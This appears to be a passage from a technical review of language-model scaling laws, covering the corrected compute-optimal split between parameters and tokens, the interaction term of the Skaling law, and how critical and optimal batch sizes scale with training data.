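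The last layer of a language model converts the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan et al. left out this layer's compute, perhaps because it used the same table of numbers as the embeddings. Looking up a token in that table takes almost no arithmetic, but computing 50,257 scores takes a lot. For a network with two layers of width 128, the 2020 formula counts 0.4 million parameters and omits 6.4 million in the last layer, so the real compute is 17 times the stated amount. For the largest 2020 model, the difference is only about 5%. Because the formula greatly understated the compute of small models, the best size at small budgets came out too low. This error shrank as the budget grew, so the best size appeared to rise too steeply.

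The warmup, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, had a similar effect. In the 2020 runs it lasted 1.6 billion tokens. For many small budgets the best run would have been shorter than that, so the models had to train for longer to get through the warmup, which again left fewer operations for parameters. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

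Optimizer settings, including the fixed batch size, were the remaining cause. Tuning the batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with a setting that controls how Adam averages past gradients, brought the exponent to about 0.5.

The learning-rate schedule mattered much less. Matching the decay to the budget lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final experiment reached 0.50 without any decay. Decay lowered the loss substantially, and by more at larger budgets, but it hardly changed which model size was best. A developer can therefore estimate the best split from runs with a constant learning rate, which saves about half the compute of the experiments.

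The result also indicates that early stopping does not by itself produce the wrong exponent. Porian et al. used the loss partway through training in their final experiment, and Hoffmann and colleagues agreed with the 2020 paper that compute-optimal training stops before convergence. This counts against another common explanation, given in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the 2020 error came from extrapolating from models that had not converged.

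A weakness of the last step is that Porian and colleagues chose the optimizer settings using models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio the experiment was meant to test. They argue that this had little effect because the original settings at small sizes already favored higher ratios, and because the same settings worked on a second dataset.

### How far the parameter count explains the gap

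Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion with almost no model training. They took the equation that Hoffmann et al. had fitted and asked what exponent the 2020 method would have produced if that equation were true.

To do this, they needed to convert total parameters into parameters without embeddings. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, its non-embedding parameters grow as the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width. They fitted

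total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N excludes embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters. Below that, the table dominates, and well above it the table hardly matters.

They then simulated 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, the range of the 2020 experiments, and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.78 with the re-estimated constants and 0.74 with the original ones. The true relation is curved on logarithmic axes, but a straight line fitted over this range gives an exponent close to the 0.73 that Kaplan et al. reported.

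Pearce and Song saw the same result in a small experiment on five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters. For the same runs, counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embeddings gave 0.74. Using one learning rate for every model, instead of the best one for each, raised the first exponent to 0.58. Changing the decay schedule moved it by only 0.03.

Both studies find that omitting the table was a major cause of the gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50, that learning rates need tuning, and that the decay schedule matters little. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the parameter count, but Porian et al. find that the long warmup also contributed substantially.

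The two explanations differ partly because Porian and colleagues explain the uncorrected exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song explain the batch-adjusted 0.73. The batch adjustment had already removed one of the causes in the table above, but not the missing compute or the long warmup.

The effect of each correction also depends on the order in which they are made, so no cause can be given a fixed share. In Porian et al.'s experiments on RefinedWeb, tuning the optimizer lowered the exponent by 0.12 when it was the only correction and by 0.10 when it came last. Their evidence on the causes is stronger because they changed the actual training setup and used about 1,000 times more compute. The simulation instead shows that even a careful analysis of good training runs could have produced an exponent of roughly 0.73.

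All three problems fade as models grow. The last layer becomes a small part of the compute, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of training, and the optimizer settings matter less. The 2020 exponent therefore described small models measured in a particular way fairly well, but it could not be reliably extrapolated to models a thousand times larger.

### What the two splits prescribe at large budgets

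The gap between the model sizes predicted by exponents of 0.73 and 0.5 grows with the compute budget. The table compares the 2020 split with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. All its values are extrapolations, and the last column uses the re-estimated Chinchilla constants, so it assumes the later equation is correct.

| Budget (PF-days) | 2020 split: parameters | 2020 split: tokens | 20 tokens per parameter: parameters | 20 tokens per parameter: tokens | Compute of 2020 split relative to the best split |
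|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 0.07 trillion | 27 billion | 0.54 trillion | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 0.13 trillion | 85 billion | 1.7 trillion | 7.5 |
| 100,000 | 5.8 trillion | 0.25 trillion | 270 billion | 5.4 trillion | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 0.46 trillion | 850 billion | 17 trillion | 37 |

For a compute budget of a million PF-days, the 2020 constants give a model size of 31 trillion parameters. That model would train on roughly half a trillion tokens with very small batches, or on roughly 1 trillion at the critical batch size, which would double the compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 0.85 trillion parameters and train on 17 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.94 for the larger model and 1.88 for the smaller one. Using 20 tokens per parameter, a model could reach a loss of 1.94 with about one thirty-seventh of the compute.

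This budget is about 100 times larger than the one at the crossing that Kaplan and colleagues identified, so they did not expect their laws to hold there. Their compute law predicts a loss of 1.33, while their data law gives a minimum of about 1.46 with a trillion tokens.

Developers did not follow the 2020 split at the scale of Llama 3.1, which took about 440,000 PF-days of compute by the formula 6ND. Under the 2020 constants, a model trained with that budget would have had 17 trillion parameters. Meta used 405 billion parameters and trained on 39 tokens per parameter.

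Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much compute the change saved by assuming the Chinchilla law was true and calculating how much more compute the 2020 split would need for the same loss. The 2020 split needed 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 compute levels, and less than ten times as much over much of the range developers used. These estimates are consistent with the first two rows of the table. The two splits were about equally efficient over the range the 2020 experiments covered.

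The factor of 3.7 is part of a total gain of 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for improvements in training methods up to 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to Transformers. They also caution that it is unclear which rule developers followed. For GPT-3's budget, for example, the 2020 constants give about 520 billion parameters, but OpenAI used 175 billion, and the earlier table lists the model's excess compute as a factor of 1.6. The historical saving was therefore probably smaller than a comparison of the two rules suggests.

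### Is 20 tokens per parameter a constant?

The Chinchilla equation assumes that parameters and data reduce the loss independently. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) showed that they often do not. They estimated how the benefit of a larger model changes with the amount of training text, and found that it rose in their data. Increasing both together therefore lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate improvements.

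Kaplan et al. had allowed for such an interaction in an equation for models trained on limited datasets,

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

The outer exponent links the two terms, because the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other. The Skaling law applies this idea to the Chinchilla equation:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, it is the Chinchilla equation. When k is below 1, more data makes extra parameters more valuable, and the reverse.

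Videau and colleagues fitted both equations to two sets of training runs, a public set of 404 called Farseer and 134 of their own. They held back the largest models and longest runs to test the predictions. On the Farseer set, the new equation reduced the average error from 1.5% to 0.5% for larger models and from 2.0% to 0.9% for longer runs. The value of k was between 0.3 and 0.45 on both sets, compared with about 0.77 on the original Chinchilla measurements, where the new equation was no better overall. The Chinchilla equation therefore fits the original experiments well but does not fit every training setup.

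The exponent k does not directly affect the best split, since raising the whole bracket to a power leaves its minimum in the same place. But fitting k changes the other constants, which can greatly change the split. When the researchers extrapolated the Farseer results to 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 230,000 PF-days, the Chinchilla equation gave a best split of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling law gave 20 to 40. Two estimates that did not assume either equation agreed with the Skaling law's range.

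That budget is almost 5,000 times larger than the largest run in the main Farseer grid, so none of these ratios is well established. As compute grows, the best number of tokens per parameter falls slowly in the Farseer fit but rises slowly in the fit to Meta's own runs. Videau and colleagues add that poorly tuned learning rates or batch sizes can shift the apparent optimum, a problem that also affected the 2020 results.

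The best split also depends on the kind of text. Ardalani and colleagues prepared 23 versions of a web dataset by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the Chinchilla equation to each version. They compared five versions, and for the least filtered one, the best model size grew as C^0.48. For the other four, the exponent was between 0.30 and 0.34, so most additional compute should go to training on more text.

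When the fits were extrapolated to the compute budget of Llama 3.1, the best model size for these versions differed by a factor of up to 14, the best token count by up to 13, and the best number of tokens per parameter by up to 182. These figures probably overstate how much text quality matters. The extrapolation spans a factor of several thousand in compute and uses the equation that was off by a factor of ten on the Farseer data. Some of the fits also gave a lowest possible loss of 0.05 to 0.5 nats, far below the 1.8 estimated from the Chinchilla runs, which suggests that the data did not determine the constants well.

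Evidence on the direction of the effect is also mixed. DeepSeek found that cleaner text favored larger models, with an exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2, whereas filtering in Ardalani et al.'s experiments favored more tokens. Porian and colleagues obtained 0.52 on OpenWebText2 and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable starting point for a developer with no measurements, but a large run justifies a new estimate on the text it will use, with models big enough that the last layer and the warmup account for little of the compute.

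## Whether the critical batch size follows loss, data or model size

Kaplan and colleagues made the critical batch size depend on the loss alone. Later experiments link it to the number of training tokens instead and show that model size hardly matters. A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore use much larger batches than the 2020 formula allows. This revision also affects how a growing compute budget is split between batch size and training steps.

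### Three quantities that change together

In compute-optimal training, a larger compute budget is used to train a larger model on more text, and the loss falls. If the critical batch size rises at the same time, any of these three changes could explain it. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a series of models on about 20 tokens per parameter and found that the critical batch size grew as N^0.47, where N is the number of parameters. Because the number of tokens, D, was proportional to N, D^0.47 fits just as well, and so would some power of the loss.

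The effects of loss and data also can't be separated within a single training run, because the loss falls as the number of tokens rises. A larger model reaches a given loss with fewer tokens, so Kaplan et al. could separate the two effects only by comparing models of different sizes, and they had just two sizes to compare.

A better experiment varies model size and data separately. Researchers can train models of several sizes on the same number of tokens, then train one model size on different numbers of tokens. Loss falls as either increases, so if loss determines the critical batch size, the critical batch size should rise in both cases. If data determines it, it should rise only with the number of tokens.

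### Varying model size and data separately

Zhang et al. ran this experiment with models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on C4 with sequences of 512 tokens, using batches of 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens.

They wanted to know how many steps each batch size needs to reach a target loss. With a decaying learning rate, they would have had to choose the number of steps before training started. They therefore kept the learning rate constant after warmup and evaluated a running average of the model's parameters, which removes much of the noise that decay would otherwise remove. They could then use a single run to measure how many steps the model took to reach each loss. In tests on the 151-million-parameter model, this method was about as efficient as a cosine schedule.

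For each model, the target was the loss it reached with a small batch of 256 sequences, or 131,000 tokens. They fitted the number of steps needed at batch size B as

steps = a + b/B.

This is another form of the steps-tokens relation, where a is the minimum number of steps and b is the minimum number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues define the critical size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more tokens than the small batch. It was 0.38 million tokens for the smallest compute-optimal model and 1.3 million for the largest.

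The table compares the growth in their fits with the growth that Kaplan et al.'s formula predicts from the change in loss.

| What changed | Loss | Growth predicted from loss | Growth in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 14 times larger, 3.07 billion tokens | 3.37 to 3.06 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 14 times more tokens, 302 million parameters | 3.27 to 2.94 | 1.7 times | 3.5 times |

The loss fell by 9% in one case and 10% in the other, so a rule based only on loss predicts similar growth in the critical batch size for both, whatever its exponent. But the fitted growth was much larger when the extra compute went to data.

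Models trained on the same amount of text also had similar critical batch sizes, even when their losses differed. After 24.6 billion tokens, the 302-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.94 and the 1.2-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.74. Kaplan et al.'s formula predicts a 40% higher critical batch size for the larger model, but the two models' curves of relative steps against batch size nearly coincided. Whether a model was enlarged by making it wider or deeper also made little difference.

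Their graph comparing context lengths measures batch size in tokens, which helps with the earlier question of whether to count tokens or sequences. The curves for context lengths of 512 to 4,096 tokens match when batches contain the same number of tokens, at least for a model with 151 million parameters.

### Reading the formula in the right units

For the 302-million-parameter model, the fit is

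critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47.

The paper's forecasts match this formula only if D is in millions of tokens and the batch size is in sequences of 512 tokens. Later papers usually take both to be in tokens, which gives a batch size of 1.9 million tokens when D is 30 billion. The paper's forecast is 2,833 sequences, or 1.45 million tokens. With both quantities in tokens, the coefficient should be about 17.8.

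A safety margin can offset the error, which is modest. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the formula to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens. It takes 20% off the result, which nearly cancels the error, and then rounds down to a power of two. For a run of 152 billion tokens, this gives a batch of about 2.1 million tokens.

### Why more data might allow larger batches

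Zhang and colleagues give separate theoretical arguments about model size and data. For model size, they argue that if initial weights and learning rates scale suitably with width, sufficiently wide networks follow almost the same loss curve when they train on the same batches. This should hold for both large and small batches, so the critical batch size stops depending on width.

The theorem does not give the width at which this happens. The models in the experiment had not reached that width, since their losses still fell from 3.37 to 3.06 as they grew. The argument therefore makes the result plausible but does not fully explain it.

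For data, they analyzed linear regression trained with SGD on D examples. With D fixed, the final error depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio. The parameters do not move far enough to reach the solution if the ratio is too low, and too much noise remains if it is too high. The best ratio falls as D grows, because a longer run has more steps to reach the solution.

A developer can lower the ratio by reducing the learning rate or by enlarging the batch. Enlarging the batch takes fewer steps, so the best choice is the highest stable learning rate with the largest batch that keeps the ratio at its best value. This batch grows as

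D^(1 − a/min(b, 2a + 1)).

Here a describes how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from one direction to the next, and b describes how quickly the useful signal falls. The critical batch size grows as the square root of D if a = 2 and b = 4, and does not grow if b is no larger than a. The exponent can lie between zero and two thirds depending on the data, so the theory explains why the critical batch size can grow with D but does not predict the exponent of 0.47.

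### A power law fitted to many training lengths

Bergsma and colleagues reached a similar result with a learning rate that decays to zero, which is closer to how developers train models in practice. They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter.

Because decay requires a fixed number of steps, they could not read the steps needed for a target loss off a single run. Instead, for each batch size, they trained a model on several amounts of text, fitted a curve of final loss against tokens, and used it to work out how many tokens were needed to reach the target. This gave one pair of steps and tokens per batch size, all for the same loss. They fitted the steps-tokens relation to these pairs to find the minimum steps and minimum tokens, and from those the critical batch size as Kaplan et al. define it.

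Across model sizes and target losses, they obtained

B_crit ≈ 96 × D_min^0.462 tokens,

where D_min is the minimum number of tokens. When they plotted critical batch size against loss, the points for different model sizes fell on separate, roughly parallel lines instead of one curve. At the same loss, a small model trained for a long time had a larger critical batch size than a large model trained briefly.

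Older results with BERT, a 2018 language model, agree with the law. Researchers cut BERT's training time from three days to 76 minutes, mainly by raising the batch size to 4 million tokens. Raising it from 8.4 million to 16.8 million gave no further speedup. For BERT's 85 billion training tokens, Bergsma et al. estimate a critical batch size of about 12 million, between those two values.

They regard the close match between their exponent of 0.462 and the 0.47 of Zhang and colleagues as a sign of a fundamental relationship. The match is less exact than it looks, because the two studies define the critical size differently. Under the 20% definition, the critical size equals one fifth of B_crit plus a constant 157,000 tokens, which comes from the small batch used for comparison. This constant makes up 41% of the critical size for the smallest compute-optimal model but only 12% for the largest,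 so the critical size grows proportionally more slowly than B_crit.

Without the constant, the published curves for compute-optimal models give a B_crit that grows as about D^0.62. Zhang et al. themselves report exponents between 0.44 and 0.48 for thresholds from 10% to 50%. Bergsma and colleagues also got a higher exponent, between 0.49 and 0.53, when they included all their runs. An exponent of roughly one half is reasonable, but its second decimal place is not reliable.

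### Measuring the critical size during a run

These critical sizes describe whole runs at a constant batch size. Merrill and colleagues' tests on OLMo checkpoints show how the critical size changes during a run. When they multiplied the batch size by k, they multiplied the learning rate by √k, a common rule for Adam.

At both model sizes tested, the critical batch size rose from near zero to about 17 million tokens and then leveled off, which supports the view that model size matters little. The starting value is near zero only relative to the later ones, because the smallest batch tried at the start had 64 documents, or about 260,000 tokens.

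The leveling off is harder to reconcile with a power law in data. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the best constant batch size for a run is roughly the average of the critical sizes over that run. If the critical size grows as the square root of the tokens seen so far, this average is two thirds of the final value and also grows as the square root. But if the critical size levels off at 17 million tokens, the average also levels off, approaching 17 million.

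The test may have caused some of the leveling off. Each test continued training for only 2 billion tokens, which allows 119 steps at a batch size of 17 million tokens and 60 at 34 million. Adam's running averages take time to adjust after a change in batch size, so very large batches may do badly because the test is too short. The authors acknowledge that a longer test could give larger critical batch sizes. They also chose the loss tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily.

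These measurements also strengthen their case against the gradient noise scale, which was far too low as an estimate of the critical batch size. The two followed roughly similar trends for the 1-billion-parameter model but not for the larger one, so a developer could not measure the ratio between them once and use it to correct later estimates.

### Growing the batch during training

If the critical batch size is small at first, a run can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill et al. tested this with the 1-billion-parameter model. They started at 4.2 million tokens per batch, then doubled the batch size after 168 billion training tokens and again after 503 billion. The table compares this run with two that used constant batch sizes. All three trained on 608 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero.

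| Batch size | Steps saved | Loss before the final decay | Loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million tokens throughout | 0 | 2.606 | 2.549 |
| Growing from 4.2 to 16.8 million | 43% | 2.589 | 2.543 |
| 16.8 million tokens throughout | 75% | 2.596 | 2.551 |

Growing the batch took 43% fewer steps than the small constant batch and ended with a loss 0.005 lower. That difference is small and comes from one run of each kind, and the small-batch model did slightly better on a set of downstream tasks, so it is safer to conclude that growing the batch saved steps without noticeable harm. The large constant batch saved far more steps, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher than the small batch's, so a developer with a deadline might prefer it.

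The advantage of the growing batch over the small one shrank from 0.017 to 0.005 during the final decay. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, offer a possible explanation. They derived the best way to spread a fixed number of tokens over a fixed number of steps, assuming that gradient noise stays constant during training. Even with constant noise, a growing batch can help, because noise from late steps has less time to average out. A falling learning rate also reduces late noise, so the two methods partly replace each other.

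In Li and colleagues' theory, the best batch size starts at half its average and grows throughout the run if the learning rate is constant, but stays constant if the learning rate falls linearly to zero. On a model with 1 billion parameters, their batch-size schedules lowered perplexity by 14.6% with a constant learning rate but by only 0.8% with a cosine learning-rate schedule. They report compute savings of 6% to 15% across models of different sizes.

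Zhou and colleagues also found a benefit from growing the batch under a constant learning rate. They raised the batch size from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million, at intervals of 125 billion training tokens, and the training loss stayed below that of a run with a constant batch size of 4 million. Comparing the runs before the learning rate decays may overstate the benefit in the finished model.

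### Comparison with Kaplan et al.'s fit

The table applies the fits to the five compute-optimal models that Zhang et al. trained. All batch sizes use the 2020 definition, under which a run at the critical size needs twice the minimum number of tokens. The column for Zhang et al. comes from their published curves.

| Parameters | Minimum tokens | Loss | Kaplan et al.'s formula | Zhang et al. | Bergsma et al.'s law |
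|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.5 billion | 3.42 | 0.6 million | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |
| 151 million | 2.9 billion | 3.24 | 0.8 million | 1.7 million | 2.3 million |
| 302 million | 5.8 billion | 3.07 | 1.0 million | 2.8 million | 3.1 million |
| 604 million | 10 billion | 2.92 | 1.3 million | 4.0 million | 4.0 million |
| 1.2 billion | 22 billion | 2.74 | 1.7 million | 5.7 million | 5.8 million |

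The two recent studies nearly agree for the larger models, although they used different text, context lengths and learning-rate schedules. Kaplan et al.'s formula gives critical batch sizes two to three times lower. These values are uncertain, because a loss on C4 is not equivalent to the same loss on WebText2 with another vocabulary. They also grow more slowly, by a factor of 2.9 from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 5.1 in the measurements.

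The gap widens for models trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. OLMo's 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of about 2.59 after 608 billion tokens. At that loss, the 2020 formula gives a critical batch size of 2.3 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues measured about 17 million by their more lenient test, and extrapolating Bergsma et al.'s law gives 27 million. Training such a model for longer barely lowers its loss, so a formula based on loss gives only a slightly larger critical batch size.

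Some evidence still suggests that the critical batch size follows loss. Aach and colleagues found similar noise scales at equal loss in models of very different sizes, as Kaplan et al. had assumed. But the noise scale is an indirect measure of the critical batch size, while the experiments that separately varied model size and data measured training steps directly.

Schaipp's analysis of a public collection of training runs also supports the view that the critical batch size follows data size. In his fitted equation, the curve of steps against batch size barely changes with model size but shifts clearly with the number of tokens. This is weaker evidence than a direct measurement, because the equation has separate terms for model size, batch size and steps, so the result follows partly from the equation's form.

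The training method can also change the critical batch size considerably. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens with a method that confines the parameters to a hypersphere. With the learning rate tuned, the losses for batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens differed by at most 0.004. In Bergsma et al.'s runs on 12 billion tokens, increasing the batch from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens raised the loss by 0.029. A developer who changes optimizers should therefore measure the critical batch size again, even if the exponent stays the same.

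### The revised split between batch size and steps

Schaipp's equation covers model size, batch size and steps together, but he cautions that it is not the most reliable way to divide compute between model size and data. A revised split follows instead from combining two separate results. If model size and training tokens each grow as C^0.5, and the critical batch size grows as D^0.47, then

B grows as C^(0.5 × 0.47), or about C^0.24,

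and the number of steps, D/B, grows as about C^0.26.

| Quantity | 2020 exponent | Growth with 1,000 times more compute | Revised exponent | Growth with 1,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.73 | 155 times | 0.50 | 32 times |
| Batch size | 0.24 | 5.2 times | 0.24 | about 5 times |
| Steps | 0.03 | 1.2 times | 0.26 | about 6 times |

The correction therefore moved compute from model size to training steps and barely changed how fast the batch grows. Measured by exponents, larger batches account for nearly nine tenths of the growth in training tokens in the 2020 split and about half in the revised split.

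The exponent for batch size is unchanged partly by coincidence. The 2020 figure came from fits to the loss, while the revised one comes from different measurements and changes with the exponent for data. If the critical batch size grows as D^0.62, the batch grows as C^0.31 and the number of steps as C^0.19. If the critical batch size stops growing, as the OLMo measurements suggest it might, all the growth in tokens must come from more steps, so their number grows as C^0.5.

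With 1,000 times more compute, the number of steps would grow about 4-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second. For steps to grow as slowly as Kaplan et al. expected, the critical batch size would have to grow as about D^0.94, much faster than any of these studies found. Larger budgets therefore probably need substantially more steps, but how many more is uncertain.

The uncertainty is largest for the biggest training runs. Zhang et al. used models of at most 1.2 billion parameters, and Bergsma et al. had only a few runs with models above 1.7 billion. At the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1, Bergsma et al.'s law gives a critical batch size of about 120 million tokens, seven times the value at which OLMo's critical batch size stopped rising.

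## The batch size that gives the lowest loss

The critical batch size is the point beyond which enlarging the batch to speed up training mostly wastes compute. A developer with plenty of time needs the optimal batch size instead, which gives the lowest loss for a given model size and number of training tokens. In runs with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, the optimal batch is usually hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens, and it grows with the amount of training text. This contradicts the 2018 relation between steps and tokens, which implies that smaller batches always need fewer tokens and that the best batch would therefore be a single sequence. Researchers disagree about how much of this discrepancy comes from settings that nobody tuned for small batches.

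### How the optimal size differs from the critical size

Zhou and colleagues prove that the batch size with the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens also reaches that loss with the fewest tokens. Suppose batches of 1 million tokens give the lowest loss, 2.5, after 20 billion training tokens. Any other batch size gives a loss of at least 2.5 at that point, so it takes at least 20 billion tokens to reach 2.5.

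The optimal batch size can be far below the critical one. For a run of 100 billion tokens, the fits of Bergsma and colleagues give an optimal batch of about 1 million tokens and a critical batch of about 12 million. Between these sizes, a larger batch needs more tokens but fewer steps to reach the same loss. A batch below the optimal size needs more of both than the optimal batch does.

### Three fitted rules

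In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek fitted the best batch size as a function of compute, C, and obtained 0.292 × C^0.3271 tokens. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best batch size depends on the number of training tokens, D, rather than on compute. Their best batch sizes fell on a separate line for each model size when plotted against compute, but on a single line when plotted against D.

In a much larger search, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also found that the best batch size rose with the number of training tokens and hardly changed with model size. For *Predictable Scale*, they trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. For each combination of model size and training tokens, they tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, with batches from 33,000 to 4.2 million tokens. They call their fitted rules for learning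 rate and batch size Step Law.

The table shows the rules' results at 100 billion tokens, close to the largest budgets that the newer studies searched thoroughly, and at the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1. Schaipp converted DeepSeek's rule from a function of compute to a function of tokens by assuming that models are trained on the compute-optimal amount of text. The rule from Bergsma and colleagues is for sequences of 2,048 tokens.

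| Rule | Optimal batch size in tokens | At 100 billion tokens | At 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (2024), converted | 0.086 × D^0.688 | 3.2 million | 103 million |
| Step Law (2025) | 0.58 × D^0.571 | 1.1 million | 20 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues (2025) | 62.7 × D^0.383 | 1.0 million | 7.1 million |

At 100 billion tokens, the two newer rules give batch sizes that differ by less than 10%, and DeepSeek's rule gives one about three times higher. At 15.6 trillion tokens, the highest batch size is nearly 15 times the lowest. The two newer studies compared many batch sizes only at token budgets over 100 times smaller than this, so the last column mainly shows how much a difference in exponents matters.

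DeepSeek's rule gives larger batches partly because it increases batch size with model size. For training on 100 billion tokens, DeepSeek's original formula gives 1.8 million tokens per batch for a model with 1 billion parameters and 3.1 million for one with 5 billion. Bergsma and colleagues found that DeepSeek's values mostly lie between their own optimal and critical batch sizes. A developer who follows DeepSeek's rule therefore uses somewhat more compute but finishes sooner.

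The two newer studies tuned different settings. Li, Zheng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each batch size and kept weight decay at 0.1. Bergsma and colleagues tuned the weight decay and took the learning rate from a small test model, adjusting it for width. The studies also used different warmups, which may partly explain why the Step Law exponent is higher. Bergsma and colleagues warmed up for 10% of each run, while Li, Zheng and colleagues always warmed up for 2,000 steps. With a batch of 1 million tokens, 2,000 steps take 2 billion tokens, which was their entire smallest budget. A fixed warmup therefore penalizes large batches in short runs, much as it distorted the estimate of the best model size in the 2020 experiments.

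Small errors in batch size raise the loss only slightly near the optimum. Li, Zheng and colleagues tested several rules on a model they had left out of their fit, with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The batch size and learning rate from Step Law gave a loss 0.09% above the best of 120 combinations, and those from DeepSeek's rule gave a loss 0.93% above it. These figures include the effect of errors in the learning rate, so the effect of batch size alone is unclear.

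The same flatness makes the exponent hard to measure. Schaipp refitted a power law to the best batch sizes in the Step Law data and got an exponent of 0.584 with all the runs, but 0.468 without the runs at the largest token budget for each model size. The choice of runs could therefore explain part of the gap between 0.571 and 0.383.

### A law with separate terms for batch size and steps

These rules give the best batch size but do not predict the loss. The Chinchilla equation predicts the loss but ignores the batch size. Schaipp's three-term law, published in July 2026, combines the two:

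L(N, B, S) = E + A/N^α + P/B^β + Q/S^γ.

N is the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens and S the number of steps. The other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model, batch and number of steps, and the other three terms are the extra loss from limiting each one. The formula resembles bounds on the loss in optimization theory, which have one term that shrinks as the batch size grows and another that shrinks as the number of steps grows.

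With D training tokens, S = D/B, so the last two terms become

P/B^β + Q × B^γ/D^γ.

A larger batch lowers the first of these and raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives βP/B^β = γQ × B^γ/D^γ, and hence

B_opt = [βP/(γQ)]^(1/(β+γ)) × D^(γ/(β+γ)).

N does not appear, because the term for model size contains neither B nor S. Substituting B_opt back makes both remaining terms proportional to D^(−τ), where τ = βγ/(β+γ). The law then becomes

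L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + K/D^τ,

where K combines the other constants. This is the Chinchilla form. In this account, the Chinchilla equation describes runs that all use their best batch size.

Schaipp fitted the law to 246 of the Step Law results, taking the best learning rate for each combination of model size, batch size and steps. The fit gave β = 0.139 and γ = 0.182, so that

B_opt = 0.667 × D^0.566.

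At 100 billion tokens, this rule gives a batch size of 1.1 million tokens, the same as Step Law to two digits. Both rules come from the same training runs, so their agreement shows that the new method recovers the known answer but does not confirm it independently.

The method needs fewer runs than fitting a power law directly to the best batch sizes, which requires a full sweep, usually five to ten sizes, for every model size and token budget. Fitting the three-term law also uses the runs whose batch size was not the best. When Schaipp kept only two randomly chosen batch sizes per sweep, or 28% of the runs, the law still gave an exponent of 0.555, while a direct fit to the same reduced data gave 0.210. Every remaining batch size still needs its own search for the best learning rate, so the total number of runs stays large.

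The equation assumes this independence from model size, so Schaipp also fitted each model size separately. The exponent for the best batch size was between 0.76 and 0.79 for the two smallest models and about 0.5 for the largest. This trend may be noise, because the small models had only 13 data points each and the combined law predicted the held-out runs slightly better. But the results don't rule out some effect of model size.

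A more serious problem is that the fitted E was almost exactly zero, which would mean that a large enough model trained for long enough could predict text perfectly. A direct Chinchilla fit to the best runs gave E = 1.26 and a much larger exponent for data, 0.336 instead of 0.079. This is why Schaipp is cautious about using the law to divide compute. Adding a mild penalty for extreme values raised E to 0.73 but barely changed the rule for batch size, which suggests that the batch-size result is more reliable than the rest of the equation.

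The constants fitted to a second collection of runs, from the OpenEuroLLM project, imply an exponent of about 0.69. This is noticeably higher than 0.566, but the predicted best batch at 100 billion tokens is still about 0.9 million. Theoretical predictions of the exponent also vary. If both optimization terms shrink as a square root, the best batch grows as D^0.5. *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods* (2026) derives an exponent of two thirds for a related family of optimizers, with a correction for a constant that changes with batch size.

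### Why loss curves cross at a constant learning rate

Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only near the end. Zhou and colleagues trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters at one constant learning rate, with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Early in training, smaller batches reached a given loss with fewer tokens, as the 2018 relation predicts, but later the larger batches did.

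The 2018 expansion of the loss can explain this. If the loss curves equally in every direction, and the units make that curvature 1, the expected fall in the loss from one step is

ε|G|² × [1 − ½ε(1 + B_noise/B)],

where ε is the learning rate, |G|² the squared size of the true gradient and B_noise the noise scale. For a small learning rate this is positive only if B is larger than about ½ε × B_noise. The noise scale rises during training, so any fixed batch eventually becomes too small and the loss stops falling.

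Zhou and colleagues replace the 2018 relation with a three-part curve. As the number of steps grows, the tokens needed to reach a given loss first fall, then pass through a minimum, and finally rise in a straight line. The lowest point gives the optimal batch size. The slope of the straight line gives a minimum batch size, below which the model never reaches that loss. Both batch sizes grow as the target loss falls.

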